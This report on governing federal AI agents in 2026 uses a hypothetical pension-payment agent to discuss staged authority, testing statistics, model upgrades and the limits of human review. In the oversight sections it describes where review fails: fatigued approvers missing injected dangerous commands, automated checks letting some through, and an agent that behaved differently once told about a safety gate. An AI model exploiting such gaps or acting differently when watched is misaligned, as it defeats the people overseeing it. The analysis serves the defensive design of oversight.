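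Privacy is the stronger objection to keeping everything. A year of the pension agent's traces would hold about 1.2 million letters, many with names, addresses and account numbers, and thieves would have a second place to steal that information from. Chawla and Koul's software removes sensitive values before it stores anything, but keeps the structure that the tests need. The pension agency could replace each account number with a code, using the same code each time that number appears. Investigators could then see that one pensioner's record had received the code from another's letter, which is enough to diagnose the carry-over fault, but they could not see that the agent had swapped two digits. To catch such errors, the agency would have to keep the real numbers, preferably encrypted, in a separate store that few people can open.

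## Expanding an agent's authority in stages, autumn 2026

Complete records help an agency repair a failure and can also help it decide whether an agent is ready to do more. The budget office's rules provide for only two steps, a pilot and full use. Researchers studying agents in 2025 and 2026 proposed more steps, with evidence required before each one.

### Three levels of authority

In a September 2026 commentary in FedScoop, Gleb Tsipursky, a consultant who helps organisations adopt AI, proposed three levels of authority for federal AI systems, based on what each system can reach and change. Agencies have no duty to follow his proposal.

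| Level | What the system may do | Proposed safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Read approved information, analyse it and propose outputs, while a person remains responsible for acting | Ordinary controls on data, privacy and accuracy, plus human review |
| Bounded | Take reversible actions in a narrow setting | Short-lived credentials, least privilege, full logs of actions, and approval thresholds before it enters higher-impact systems |
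| Consequential | Run code in live systems, reach sensitive networks, write to outsiders without review, alter important records, or make decisions with legal, financial, security or operational consequences | Independent evaluation of capability and security, strong isolation, continuous monitoring, fast revocation of credentials, and tested incident procedures |

Tsipursky also wants every agent to come with an authority statement. It would list the agent's credentials, the networks and data it can reach, whether it can run code or contact outsiders, and what it may do without human approval. Contracting officers and chief information officers would have to approve any increase in the agent's authority.

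The pension agent's statement could fit on half a page. It might list one credential that works only for the open case, read access to the letter and the payee's record, and write access to the account and routing fields. It would also record that the agent cannot run code, browse the internet or send mail.

Such a statement would help most with the agent that only summarises letters but holds a credential for every payee's record. An official who saw "can edit all payment records" on its authority statement would know to ask why. The agency should generate the list of permissions from the payment system's settings, because a developer who fills it in from memory may forget an old credential.

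The levels are harder to apply to the agent that changes bank details. Its changes can be reversed until payday, which suggests the bounded level, but they also alter important records and have financial consequences, which suggests the consequential level. Tsipursky does not explain which level applies. It seems sensible to treat the agent as bounded while staff can still cancel its changes, and as consequential once the changes take effect unchecked. An agency in a hurry would have a reason to choose the bounded level, because independent evaluation takes time and money.

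### Testing before and during live use

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave similar advice in a notice of 24 July, after the attack on Hugging Face. It urged organisations to start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and to increase autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature. Like Tsipursky, it did not specify how much evidence justifies giving an agent more autonomy.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe four stages of testing:

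1. Simulation, in which testers give agents simplified problems and watch for early signs of trouble.
2. Sandboxed testing, with realistic constraints but no connection to the outside world.
3. A pilot on a limited amount of real work, with extra safety controls and more human oversight.
4. Full deployment, with monitoring for known failures and ways to discover new ones.

Each stage exposes more people to possible harm, so testers should investigate any result that conflicts with an earlier stage before they continue. Reid and colleagues also suggest multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor to estimate the rate in real use. If the pension agent failed on 0.2% of simulated letters and the agency chose a factor of five, it would plan for 1%, or 48 wrong changes a day. The factor should be larger when the real setting is more complex, but choosing it requires judgment.

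Reid and colleagues warn in a footnote that people often work more closely with agents in a pilot than they will later, which can hide faults that emerge when the people step back. They were writing about coordination between several agents, but the same thing could happen with one. Suppose a clerk approves each of the pension agent's changes during the pilot, and the software starts a new session with an empty memory after every approval. The agent therefore never carries an account number from one case into the next. When the agency removes the approvals, one session runs all day and the carry-over fault appears for the first time.

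Huo and colleagues turn staged testing into a checklist. Before deployment, an organisation should be able to answer yes to five questions:

- Does it record the agent's full traces?
- Has it identified the failures most likely in its own field?
- Has it written acceptance criteria that cover repeated runs, safety and compliance?
- Has it run the whole workflow in a copy of the live environment and checked the files and records that the agent changed?
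- Has it planned for rollback and decided which actions people review beforehand, which they review afterwards and which they leave to the agent?

Early in deployment, the organisation should set alerts for unusual sequences of tool calls and link each user's complaint to the matching trace. Later, it should use what it has learned to improve the agent, and report how thorough its testing has been. Huo and colleagues acknowledge that no widely accepted standard defines how much testing is enough. An agency could therefore answer yes to every question while using very weak criteria, such as a 90% success rate.

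The early stages are the easiest to see in federal practice. The Library of Congress runs an AI sandbox where employees can test an idea at little expense before the library commits to it. Natalie Buda Smith, the library's director of digital strategy, said the sandbox "does allow them to fail" and that the library drops ideas that prove infeasible, as MeriTalk (2026) reported in October. But feasibility is not enough for an agent, because a test that shows it can change a bank record reveals little about how often it will change the wrong one.

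*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a more complete example, in which agents repair faults in devices such as routers and switches in Microsoft's cloud network. At the lowest level, the agent suggests a repair and an engineer carries it out. At the next three levels, the agent acts after approval, then acts and has its work reviewed later, then acts without human involvement on approved kinds of fault. A further level lets it refine its own procedures. To move up, it must perform well for a minimum period on measures that include success, unnecessary repairs, rollbacks and how often people override it.

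Malik, who works at Microsoft, reports that the agents resolve more than 90% of well-understood faults on their own and make unnecessary repairs in fewer than 5% of cases, none of which visibly affected customers. He doesn't say how many incidents the percentages are based on, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the evidence is. The acceptable error rate also depends on the action. An unnecessary router repair may do no harm if a spare router carries the traffic, but a 5% rate at the pension agency would mean 240 unrequested changes to bank details a day.

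### The pension agent, stage by stage

A pension agency could combine these ideas in four stages. The thresholds below are examples, and an agency should set its own based on how much harm an error would cause.

| Stage | The agent's authority | Test for entry | What stops the agent or sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past letters | Works on a copy of the records | A complete trace of every run | Developers fix any fault and start again |
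| Side by side | Reads live letters and proposes changes that never take effect | No wrong account number on 30,000 past letters, and a pass on every targeted test | An attempt to open a record outside the case |
| Small share | Makes 2% of changes, or 96 a day, which the payment system holds for 24 hours | No wrong account number proposed for 30,000 live letters, and successful stop and rollback drills | An account number that is not in the payee's letter, or a monitoring failure |
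| Wider use | Makes 25% of changes, then all ordinary ones | Ten working days without an error at the smaller share, five of them under normal supervision | Three confirmed errors in a day, or one payment to the wrong person |

In the side-by-side stage, clerks process every letter as usual without seeing the agent's proposals, which might influence them. A program then compares the clerks' account numbers with the agent's. The agency receives 4,800 letters a day, so it collects 30,000 comparisons in just over six working days. If the clerks get 0.5% of the letters wrong, there will be about 150 disagreements even if the agent makes no mistakes, and a senior clerk can settle them in about 12 hours. The comparison misses letters on which the clerk and the agent make the same mistake, such as reading a 7 as a 1.

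Sending an unclear letter to a clerk should not count as an error, because otherwise the test would reward guessing. But the agency also needs to limit such referrals, because an agent that referred every letter would make no errors and still be useless.

When the agent starts making real changes, 96 a day, a clerk can check every one during its 24-hour hold. Ten days without an error would amount to only 960 correct changes, far fewer than the side-by-side stage provides. The live stage is valuable because the agent now writes to live records, so staff can find out whether the hold works, whether pensioners understand the text messages, and whether a stop takes effect within seconds.

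For the last five days, the regular reviewers should check only as many changes as they will in normal use. A separate team should check all 96 changes before the hold ends, but wait until the reviewers have finished to tell them what it found. The agency then learns what its normal supervision would have missed, and nobody loses a pension payment.

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) notes that a low rate of corrections can mean that an agent is good or that its reviewers have stopped checking carefully. It recommends periodic seeded checks, which test the reviewers by planting known errors. If the reviewers miss three of five wrong account numbers planted this way, a week without corrections is poor evidence that the agent should get more authority.

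Weber and Taneja require both evidence and a recorded human decision before an agent gains authority over a skill, but they would withdraw that authority automatically when quality drops. This makes sense because a mistaken promotion can send pensions to the wrong people, which is worse than the delay a mistaken demotion usually causes. Their requirement that the correction rate be lower than it was three review periods earlier needs changing, because an agent that needed no corrections from the start could never meet it. Weber and Taneja work at a start-up, Pheo, and their small trial measured the quality of an agent's output without testing whether their promotion rules work.

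An agent can also be demoted on just one kind of work. In Malik's system, an agent that fails too often on one type of fault has less authority over that type, and a general rise in failures can return the whole system to only giving advice. Similarly, the pension agent could keep its authority over typed letters while clerks take back the handwritten ones.

A demotion threshold has to allow for chance. If the agent makes one error in 10,000 changes, it will make about one every two days at full volume. If staff find every error, they will find three or more on the same day about three times a year, and each time the agency will demote an agent that has not become worse. If the error rate rises to 0.5%, the agent will make 24 errors a day. But if the agency relies on complaints and only 5% of the affected pensioners complain, it will hear about three or more errors on only 12% of days. It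 will then take about eight days on average to demote the agent, which will have made roughly 200 wrong changes by then. The threshold works well only if the agency also checks changes itself.

After a demotion, the agency must deal with changes that are still waiting to take effect. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent whose order is in a queue when its trading limit falls. Shajari's method attaches a version number to the agent's authority and rejects any order approved under an old number. At full volume, the pension agency could have 4,800 changes on hold when it demotes the agent, and the payment system would block all of them until somebody approved them again. Shajari tested the method only with a simulated broker, but the principle would be easy to add to a 24-hour hold.

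### What clean trials can establish

The calculation for testing a fix also works for promotion, and a shortcut called the rule of three makes it easy to apply. After n independent trials without an error, the agency can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n:

300 clean trials: 3/300 = 1%

30,000 clean trials: 3/30,000 = 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000

At its normal pace, the pension agent needs 50 hours for 30,000 trials. A clerk who spent five minutes checking each result against its letter would need 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. The agency should therefore begin with past letters whose correct answers it already knows, and then compare the agent's answers with decisions its clerks make anyway.

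Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements rise with an agent's autonomy, so the agency should not demand 30,000 clean trials for every agent. If a clerk will check every change an agent makes, 300 may be plenty.

A test that allows no errors also rejects many good agents. An agent with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 letters has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 without an error, and an agent with a rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 74% chance. An agency could decide beforehand to allow one error, but one error in 30,000 letters supports an upper limit on the error rate of only about 1.6 in 10,000. To support a limit of 1 in 10,000 while allowing one error, the agency would need to test about 47,000 letters.

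These limits assume that the trials are independent, but letters often share the same problems. Suppose the agency scans its 300 test letters in 30 batches, and a badly adjusted scanner makes the agent fail on either every letter in a batch or none. The 300 letters then count as only 30 independent trials, and the limit rises from 1% to about 9.5%.

Correlated errors also make a second model a weaker checker. Reid and colleagues (2026) cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If the agency compared two models' readings instead of using its clerks' decisions, it would miss many of the cases where both models were wrong, because their readings would match.

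Random samples can also miss rare cases. Suppose one letter in 1,000 comes from a relative who holds power of attorney. A random sample of 300 letters has a 74% chance of containing none, so an agent could fail on every such letter and still pass. A sample of 30,000 would contain about 30. If the agent handled all 30 correctly, the agency could be confident only that it fails on fewer than about one in ten such letters. Testers should therefore collect extra examples of rare but important cases.

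Even a perfect score on 30,000 honest letters doesn't show that the agent will resist prompt injection.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how little a clean result reveals about rare harms. She compares an agent that fails once in 1,000 trials with one that fails once in 2,000. The worse agent is 77% as likely as the better one to complete 520 trials without a failure, so a clean run of that length barely helps testers tell which one they have. Kaur recommends tests that better separate safe systems from unsafe ones. In one hypothetical example, 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones fail the test. Passing it once is as informative as about 4,400 ordinary trials without a failure.

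To check for the carry-over fault, a tester could give the pension agent two letters in a row and leave the account number out of the second. An agent with the fault would fill in the number from the first letter. The test would take about 12 seconds, but somebody has to think of the fault before writing it. Testing with random letters is slower but can reveal faults that nobody thought of, so the agency needs both kinds of test.

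An official who signs off on the result should also see the assumptions behind it. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies statistical limits on what agents might do, warns that such limits hold only under assumptions that audits do not test. A limit of "below 1 in 10,000" holds only for the agent that was tested and for letters like those in the test.

### When the model changes

An agency that replaces an agent's model loses much of the evidence from earlier tests. According to Reid and colleagues, even adding a tool or rewording the instructions effectively creates a different agent to test. Huo and colleagues advise continually improving an agent's instructions, memory and tools. Each improvement may be worthwhile, but it also makes the earlier tests less relevant.

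Shajari argues that an agent should not keep its authority automatically after such a change, because its name and credentials can stay the same while its behaviour changes. Evidence can also lose relevance when the agent has not changed. If two large banks merge and reissue their customers' account numbers, the pension agency will receive letters unlike the ones in its tests. The agency could return the agent to a smaller share until it has tested the agent on some of the new letters.

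*Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, likewise includes a rule that automatically demotes an agent if a model upgrade pushes an error measure past its limit. Such a rule catches a worse model only after the agency has measured it, so the agency should test the new model before giving it the old one's credentials.

The agency can still use its old logs. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes what an organisation can learn from them before it changes an agent. To test a new model, the organisation can replay the recorded inputs. If the new model takes the same actions as the old one, the recorded outcome still applies. If it acts differently, the organisation needs a fresh run, a similar case from the logs or a cautious estimate of the worst outcome.

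Suppose a new model takes the same actions as the old one on 97% of 30,000 recorded letters. Staff then have to check only the other 900, which takes 75 hours instead of the 2,500 needed to check them all. The agency needs the same things for this comparison as for reproducing a failure: fixed random seeds and serving software, good logs, and a copy of the records as they were before each case.

Zhao and colleagues tested a related change in an isolated command-line environment. They wanted to predict the effect of adding a safety gate that refuses risky commands and lets the agent try again. They could not tell from a log of 7,200 runs whether either of two such gates was acceptable, because the log contained no refusals and therefore no record of what the agent would do after one. The researchers then restored the saved state at each point where a gate would have acted and reran only those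 cases. They reached the same decisions as in live tests, with about half as many agent calls.

Their results also support the warning about supervised pilots. When the researchers told the agent about the gate, its behaviour in the test no longer predicted its behaviour in live runs. If a pension agent's instructions say that a clerk will check every change, the agent may act differently after the agency deletes that sentence.

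Some agencies reduce the problem by changing models less often. An IT director at the National Nuclear Security Administration said in October that the agency uses only specific models so that it can trust what they will produce (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). This keeps its test evidence valid, but the agency may miss the better consistency of newer models. By contrast, under Hegseth's instruction to deploy models within 30 days of release, an office that had to repeat all four stages for each new model could still be testing one when the next arrived.

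### Whether stages slow the mission

The pension agency's plan takes about six weeks. Testing the agent on past letters takes a few days, and the side-by-side stage takes seven working days. The agent then handles 2% of the work for ten working days and 25% for ten more. Because clerks do most of the work throughout, an official under pressure could fairly object that each week of testing makes thousands of pensioners wait longer for an answer.

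The usual reply is that limited use can begin long before full approval. Tsipursky makes this argument in FedScoop, where he presents his levels as a way to speed up adoption. He cites a NIST finding that security concerns are themselves a barrier to using agents. Reid and colleagues likewise report in 2026 that many agents never get beyond experiments because risk assessors will not authorise a system whose behaviour they cannot predict. As one possible solution, they discuss treating an agent more like an apprentice and letting evidence accumulate over time.

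A narrow first stage gives the official who signs the pension agent's ATO a definite risk to accept. She would be authorising 96 changes a day to two fields, with a day to cancel each one, and wouldn't have to predict everything the agent might do with all 4,800 daily letters. The six-week plan is much faster if approval for full use would otherwise take six months, but a month slower if it would take two weeks.

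Starting early lets an agency learn sooner, but it doesn't save work right away. When the agent handles 2% of the letters, a clerk needs eight hours to check its 96 changes, about as long as it would take to make them by hand. The first real savings come at 25%, when the agent handles 1,200 letters a day that would otherwise occupy about 12 clerks.

That knowledge can still be valuable. Joe Croghan, an informatics official at the National Institutes of Health, said AI had helped his institute reach the point of failure in days instead of months, according to Will. His institute does research and tolerates a good deal of risk, so a benefits agency could not take the same approach everywhere, but it could do so with past letters and side-by-side trials, where a failure harms nobody.

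Stages can create new queues. Buda Smith told the same conference that the Library of Congress often receives more sandbox proposals than it can support, because it gives each one a lot of help. Requiring a new ATO for every stage would make the queues worse. An agency could instead have the official sign one ATO for the whole plan, with the entry tests and demotion rules as conditions.

Expanding an agent's authority in stages works poorly for some missions. An office that handles 20 unusual cases a month would need 15 months to collect 300 trials, so it would have to rely on tight access limits and human checks instead of statistics. When an agent recommends military targets, officers can compare its proposals with human decisions in exercises and past operations. But strikes can't be reversed, so officers cannot then run a small trial in which faults in real use would do little harm.

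## Human supervision with fewer staff, autumn 2026

An agency that expands an AI agent's authority in stages needs clerks to check the agent's work before each expansion. On 21 October 2026, two federal officials at a technology conference in Washington disagreed about whether agencies can still spare clerks for this work.

### The October dispute

Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, said that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" in government after staff cuts and with little contract support. He wanted agents to do the work and then report back (Will, FedScoop). He would let an agent run without a person only if the agency had a sound way to manage risk, had analysed its networks and had a buffer zone between its internal systems and the outside world. He also wanted continuous monitoring and minimal access for agents, and said he would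 not give an agent his own privileges (MeriTalk, 2026).

Ajay Phogat, who advises the chief information officer of Customs and Border Protection, told the same audience that a human "has always to be in the loop". He compared using AI to handing a child a gun, saying the adult is "still responsible for the consequences".

Rojas gave no staffing figures for his department, but the Pentagon eliminated about 78,000 civilian posts in 2025, roughly a tenth of the total, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*. If an agency requires approvals that nobody has time to carry out properly, they delay work and give little protection. But a staff shortage does not make it safe to reduce supervision. An agency that cannot supervise an agent can instead run it more slowly or give it fewer kinds of work. Staff cuts also make failures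 harder to fix, because the agency has fewer people to repair the records.

Phogat's point about responsibility is sound, and his agency makes decisions that are hard to undo. For example, a traveller whom officers wrongly turn away may miss a funeral. But a manager can be responsible for an agent without approving each of its actions, and it is unfair to hold a clerk responsible for the result of an approval they had six seconds to make.

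Rojas and Phogat may disagree less than their phrases suggest. Rojas objected to involving a person at every step, and Phogat did not specify in the reported remarks how often a person should intervene.

### Three forms of supervision

A person can approve an action before it happens, watch the agent work and stop it if necessary, or review its work afterwards. M-25-21 lets each agency decide which level of oversight suits a high-impact use.

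With approval, the pension agency's payment system would hold every change until a clerk accepted it. Of the three, only approval gives someone the chance to stop each wrong change before it takes effect, but the agent can then work only as fast as the clerks can review its changes.

With monitoring, the agent acts freely while an employee watches for alerts and can cut off its access. One employee can cover several agents this way, but may miss failures that don't trigger an alert. The network monitoring Rojas described could detect the pension agent contacting an unfamiliar computer, but not a wrong account number, so the agency would also have to monitor the content of the agent's changes.

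A clerk can review some or all of the changes after the agent makes them. Checking only a sample takes the least staff time and lets the agency estimate how often the agent makes mistakes. But the agency may have already paid out the money by the time the clerk finds a mistake, unless the payment system holds changes for a day and she reviews them during the hold.

### How many reviewers the pension agency needs

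The pension agent makes 600 changes an hour. If a clerk needs two minutes to check each change against its letter, an hour of the agent's work takes 20 hours to approve. The agency therefore needs 20 reviewers to keep up, and more once it allows for breaks.

That is still fewer than the 50 clerks needed to process the letters by hand, so the agent saves staff even with full approval. But the saving depends heavily on each check taking two minutes. If a proper check took five, the agency would need 50 reviewers and save no staff.

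One reviewer can check a random 5% of the changes:

600 × 5% = 30 checks an hour, which take 60 minutes

If the agent gets 0.5% of changes wrong, and the reviewer catches every error she sees, then:

30 × 0.5% = 0.15 errors caught an hour

1 / 0.15 ≈ 6.7 hours, on average, until she catches the first

600 × 0.5% × 6.7 ≈ 20 errors made by then

She could do worse than the average. About one time in 20, she would still have caught nothing after 20 hours, and by then the agent would have made about 60 errors.

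Checking a 5% sample catches one error in 20, so the agent makes about 20 errors before the first is caught, whatever its error rate. A higher error rate means it reaches 20 sooner. The carry-over fault would produce 20 wrong changes in two minutes.

The reviewer sees only one or two of the 24 scattered errors in an eight-hour day. Random review is a good way to measure an agent's performance and discover new faults, but it protects few pensioners from errors.

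### How often reviewers miss errors

All of these figures assume that a reviewer notices every error in front of her. Recent experiments suggest that this is much too optimistic.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills a series of small tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent produced code with a defect that the supplied tests did not detect. Participants readily noticed defects that made a test fail, but they found and fixed only 28 of the 71 (39%) that the tests did not detect, even though the researchers had told them that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

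People who caught a hidden defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. An agency that sets its staffing by how fast reviewers currently work may therefore be relying on checks too quick to catch such defects. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, but people who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

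A larger trial had worse results. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers using the company's coding agent, which asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the command in one request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A pension reviewer who makes 30 checks an hour would reach 50 in less than two hours.

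Anthropic was promoting an automated check as the alternative, and says its software blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a practice environment where a bad approval could not hurt them, so people protecting their own files might read requests more carefully. But real users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, which is consistent with many of them clicking without reading.

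In the trial, the automated check let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of those. An agency that puts a tired reviewer behind an automatic filter should not expect her to catch much of what the filter misses. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The table applies both catch rates to the pension agent, with an error rate of 0.5% and an eight-hour day.

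| Share of errors reviewers catch | Errors a day that get past full approval | Working hours until a 5% review first catches one | Errors made by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 6.7 | 20 |
| 39% | About 15 | 17 | 51 |
| 13.6% | About 21 | 49 | 147 |

On the worst assumption, the agency would employ 20 people to approve changes and still let through 21 of the day's 24 errors.

Pension reviewers would probably do better than that, since comparing two account numbers is easier than finding a fault in a program. But their work is more monotonous. A reviewer who makes 240 checks a day will see about one error, and after roughly 239 correct results she will come to expect the agent to be right. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on overseeing AI is conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Neither 39% nor 13.6% is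 a reliable forecast for a federal office, but an agency can measure its own rate by planting errors for its reviewers to find.

### Making the most of a few reviewers

Reviewers miss errors partly because agents ask for approval too often and give too little information when they ask. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request was uninformative, such as a command shown without its effect on the user's files. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

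A long record of the agent's steps is not much better. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people supervised an agent that worked in a web browser. One participant believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, although the cart held two. The researchers later designed a clearer display and tested it on another 12 people, who found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

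This is a reason for the pension agency to show the reviewer the relevant line of the letter beside the number now in the payment system, without the agent's explanation. She would then compare two pieces of evidence instead of judging whether an explanation sounds reasonable.

The agency can also ask clerks for fewer decisions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that its coding agent made 84% fewer permission requests when it could act freely inside an isolated workspace. The pension agent works on live records, so isolation cannot reduce its requests this way. But if ordinary software cleared 84% of the changes by finding the same account number printed clearly in the payee's letter, clerks would have 96 changes an hour left to approve. That would take four reviewers instead of 20, though forged letters would still get through.

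Even a single reviewer can find more errors if her sample is chosen by risk. If a tenth of the letters are handwritten and cause 80% of the errors, she could spend her hour on 30 of the 60 handwritten ones. She would see an average of 1.2 errors an hour, compared with 0.15 in a random sample. If she missed none, she would catch her first after about 50 minutes. The agency should still use some checks on randomly chosen letters, because a new fault may appear among the typed ones.

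People seem to take larger decisions more seriously than small ones. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual requests. A pension supervisor might therefore do more good by spending an hour on a proposed change to the agent's instructions than by approving 30 more account numbers. However, users may have rejected some safe plans because they wanted something different.

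Reviewers' alertness fades quickly after a visible failure. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between. The samples are small, but the results suggest that planting one error a month would do little to keep reviewers alert.

Over time, reviewers can lose the skill that qualifies them to review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), applies to agents what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system does, the less practice people get at the work they may have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating staff, training them to recognise fatigue and preserving their knowledge of the work. The pension agency could have each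 reviewer process letters by hand for an hour a day. That would take an eighth of her time, which is a lot for an office with one reviewer, but it would help her stay able to do the agent's job when it stops.

### What federal officials told Booz Allen

In April 2026 Booz Allen, which sells technology and consulting to federal agencies, surveyed 105 federal officials involved in IT and cybersecurity. Of these, 58% said their agencies had deployed or were piloting agents, while 28% were highly confident they could deploy them securely. Booz Allen (2026) called this a growing gap between deployment and trust.

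The detailed results are less dramatic. In Booz Allen's *AI is Now the Central Challenge of Federal Cybersecurity* (2026), 51% of the officials said their agencies were piloting or testing agents, and only 7%, about seven people, said they had them in production. Half were moderately confident, which is reasonable during a pilot. A single survey also cannot show that a gap is growing.

Booz Allen sells help that worried officials might buy, so it benefits from alarming results. Even if it had picked the 105 respondents at random, each of the main percentages could be off by about nine points in either direction. The 58% is a share of officials, not agencies, and several respondents may work for the same agency. They also answered before the joint security guidance in May and the Hugging Face attack in July, either of which could have changed their minds.

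Booz Allen asked the officials what would most increase their confidence in using more agents, and 56% chose better tools for monitoring agents' behaviour as one of their two answers. Rojas wanted something similar.

### Who answers for an agent's failure

Booz Allen also asked who is primarily accountable if an agent causes a security incident or an operational failure. The largest group, 26%, named the owner of the program that uses the agent. Another 22% named the IT organisation, 21% a dedicated AI governance office and 10% a cybersecurity or risk office. The remaining 22% said it was unclear.

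Agencies can sensibly choose different owners, as long as each one has chosen. The spread of answers, which Booz Allen reads as a lack of consensus, is therefore less worrying than the 22% of officials, about 23 people, who said their own agencies had not settled the question.

Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner interviewed six German officials from six agencies for *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025). In these agencies, separate units or individuals handled data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, and could veto projects. Project teams consulted them at particular moments, such as when a project started or began to process a new kind of data. After giving approval, these reviewers generally had no further involvement. Their relationship with project teams was often adversarial, and some teams reduced a project's scope before showing it to them.

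This arrangement suits a system that changes rarely and stays within one department, but an agent acts all day and uses tools and databases that belong to several. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that the departments using an agent must do much of the daily supervision, with some central coordination. The shortage that Rojas described would hinder this proposal, since their interviewees also said that staff outside the digital units had heavy workloads and few digital skills. There were only six interviewees, recruited through a course that Schmitz coordinated, and they cannot represent German government, let alone American agencies. But US agencies divide responsibility in a similar way, since one official may accept an agent's AI risk and another its security risk.

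At the pension agency, the benefits office would be responsible for the work, the IT office would run the software and the credentials, and the security team would watch the logs. If the carry-over fault began, the security team would see valid changes by an authorised agent, the IT office would see software running normally, and the benefits office would get a few calls from puzzled people. Each could do its own job competently while the fault continued, much as OpenAI's teams each had part of the warning before the Hugging Face attack.

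Unclear authority also delays shutting off a faulty agent. If the security team spends half an hour finding a benefits manager who will agree to switch it off, the fault spoils another 300 records. The agency could let any of the three offices stop the agent without permission, but let only one named manager in the benefits office restart it. That manager would answer for the agent's results and need enough authority over IT to get faults repaired.

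The Pentagon's working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. Four parts of the department told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that, during the gap, they had run into problems the council could have eased. GAO recommended giving the council a charter that sets a meeting schedule and assigns duties to its members, and the Pentagon agreed.

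### GAO officials' views in November

Nick Marinos, who leads GAO's work on IT and cybersecurity, told a conference in November 2026 that human involvement remains necessary, particularly as agencies automate more of their security operations. His reasons, as ExecutiveGov reported, were that automated systems relying on inaccurate or incomplete data could make decisions that create new weaknesses, and that agencies may struggle to protect their networks if they cannot see how their AI tools work.

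His first reason supports human judgment only where people have better information than the system. If a reviewer consults the same outdated database as the agent, she will confirm its mistake. His second reason supports documentation and monitoring, which Rojas would accept. Marinos was also speaking about cybersecurity, so his remarks do not settle how closely a clerk should supervise changes to pension records.

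In its August strategy for its own use of AI, GAO (2026) promised to keep a human in the loop for critical decisions, a narrower commitment than Phogat's "always". An agency with this rule must decide which decisions are critical, and one that is short of staff has a reason to count few as critical.

At the November conference, Sterling Thomas, GAO's chief scientist, said he expected federal AI use to slow over the next eight to ten months as the trials and discounts agencies have relied on expire. To save money on wasted processing, he advised agencies to monitor whether agents retain the information they need and to reset those that do not before putting them back to work. Resetting agents can also help with supervision. The pension agent retains too much information, and clearing its memory after every letter would prevent this without using any of a reviewer's time.

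When the discounts end, higher prices could also leave less money for reviewers at an agency that planned to fund them with savings from the agent. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026), some officials reported already having difficulty finding technical experts to evaluate contractors' AI proposals. Their agencies may struggle to judge a vendor's claim that its agent needs little supervision.
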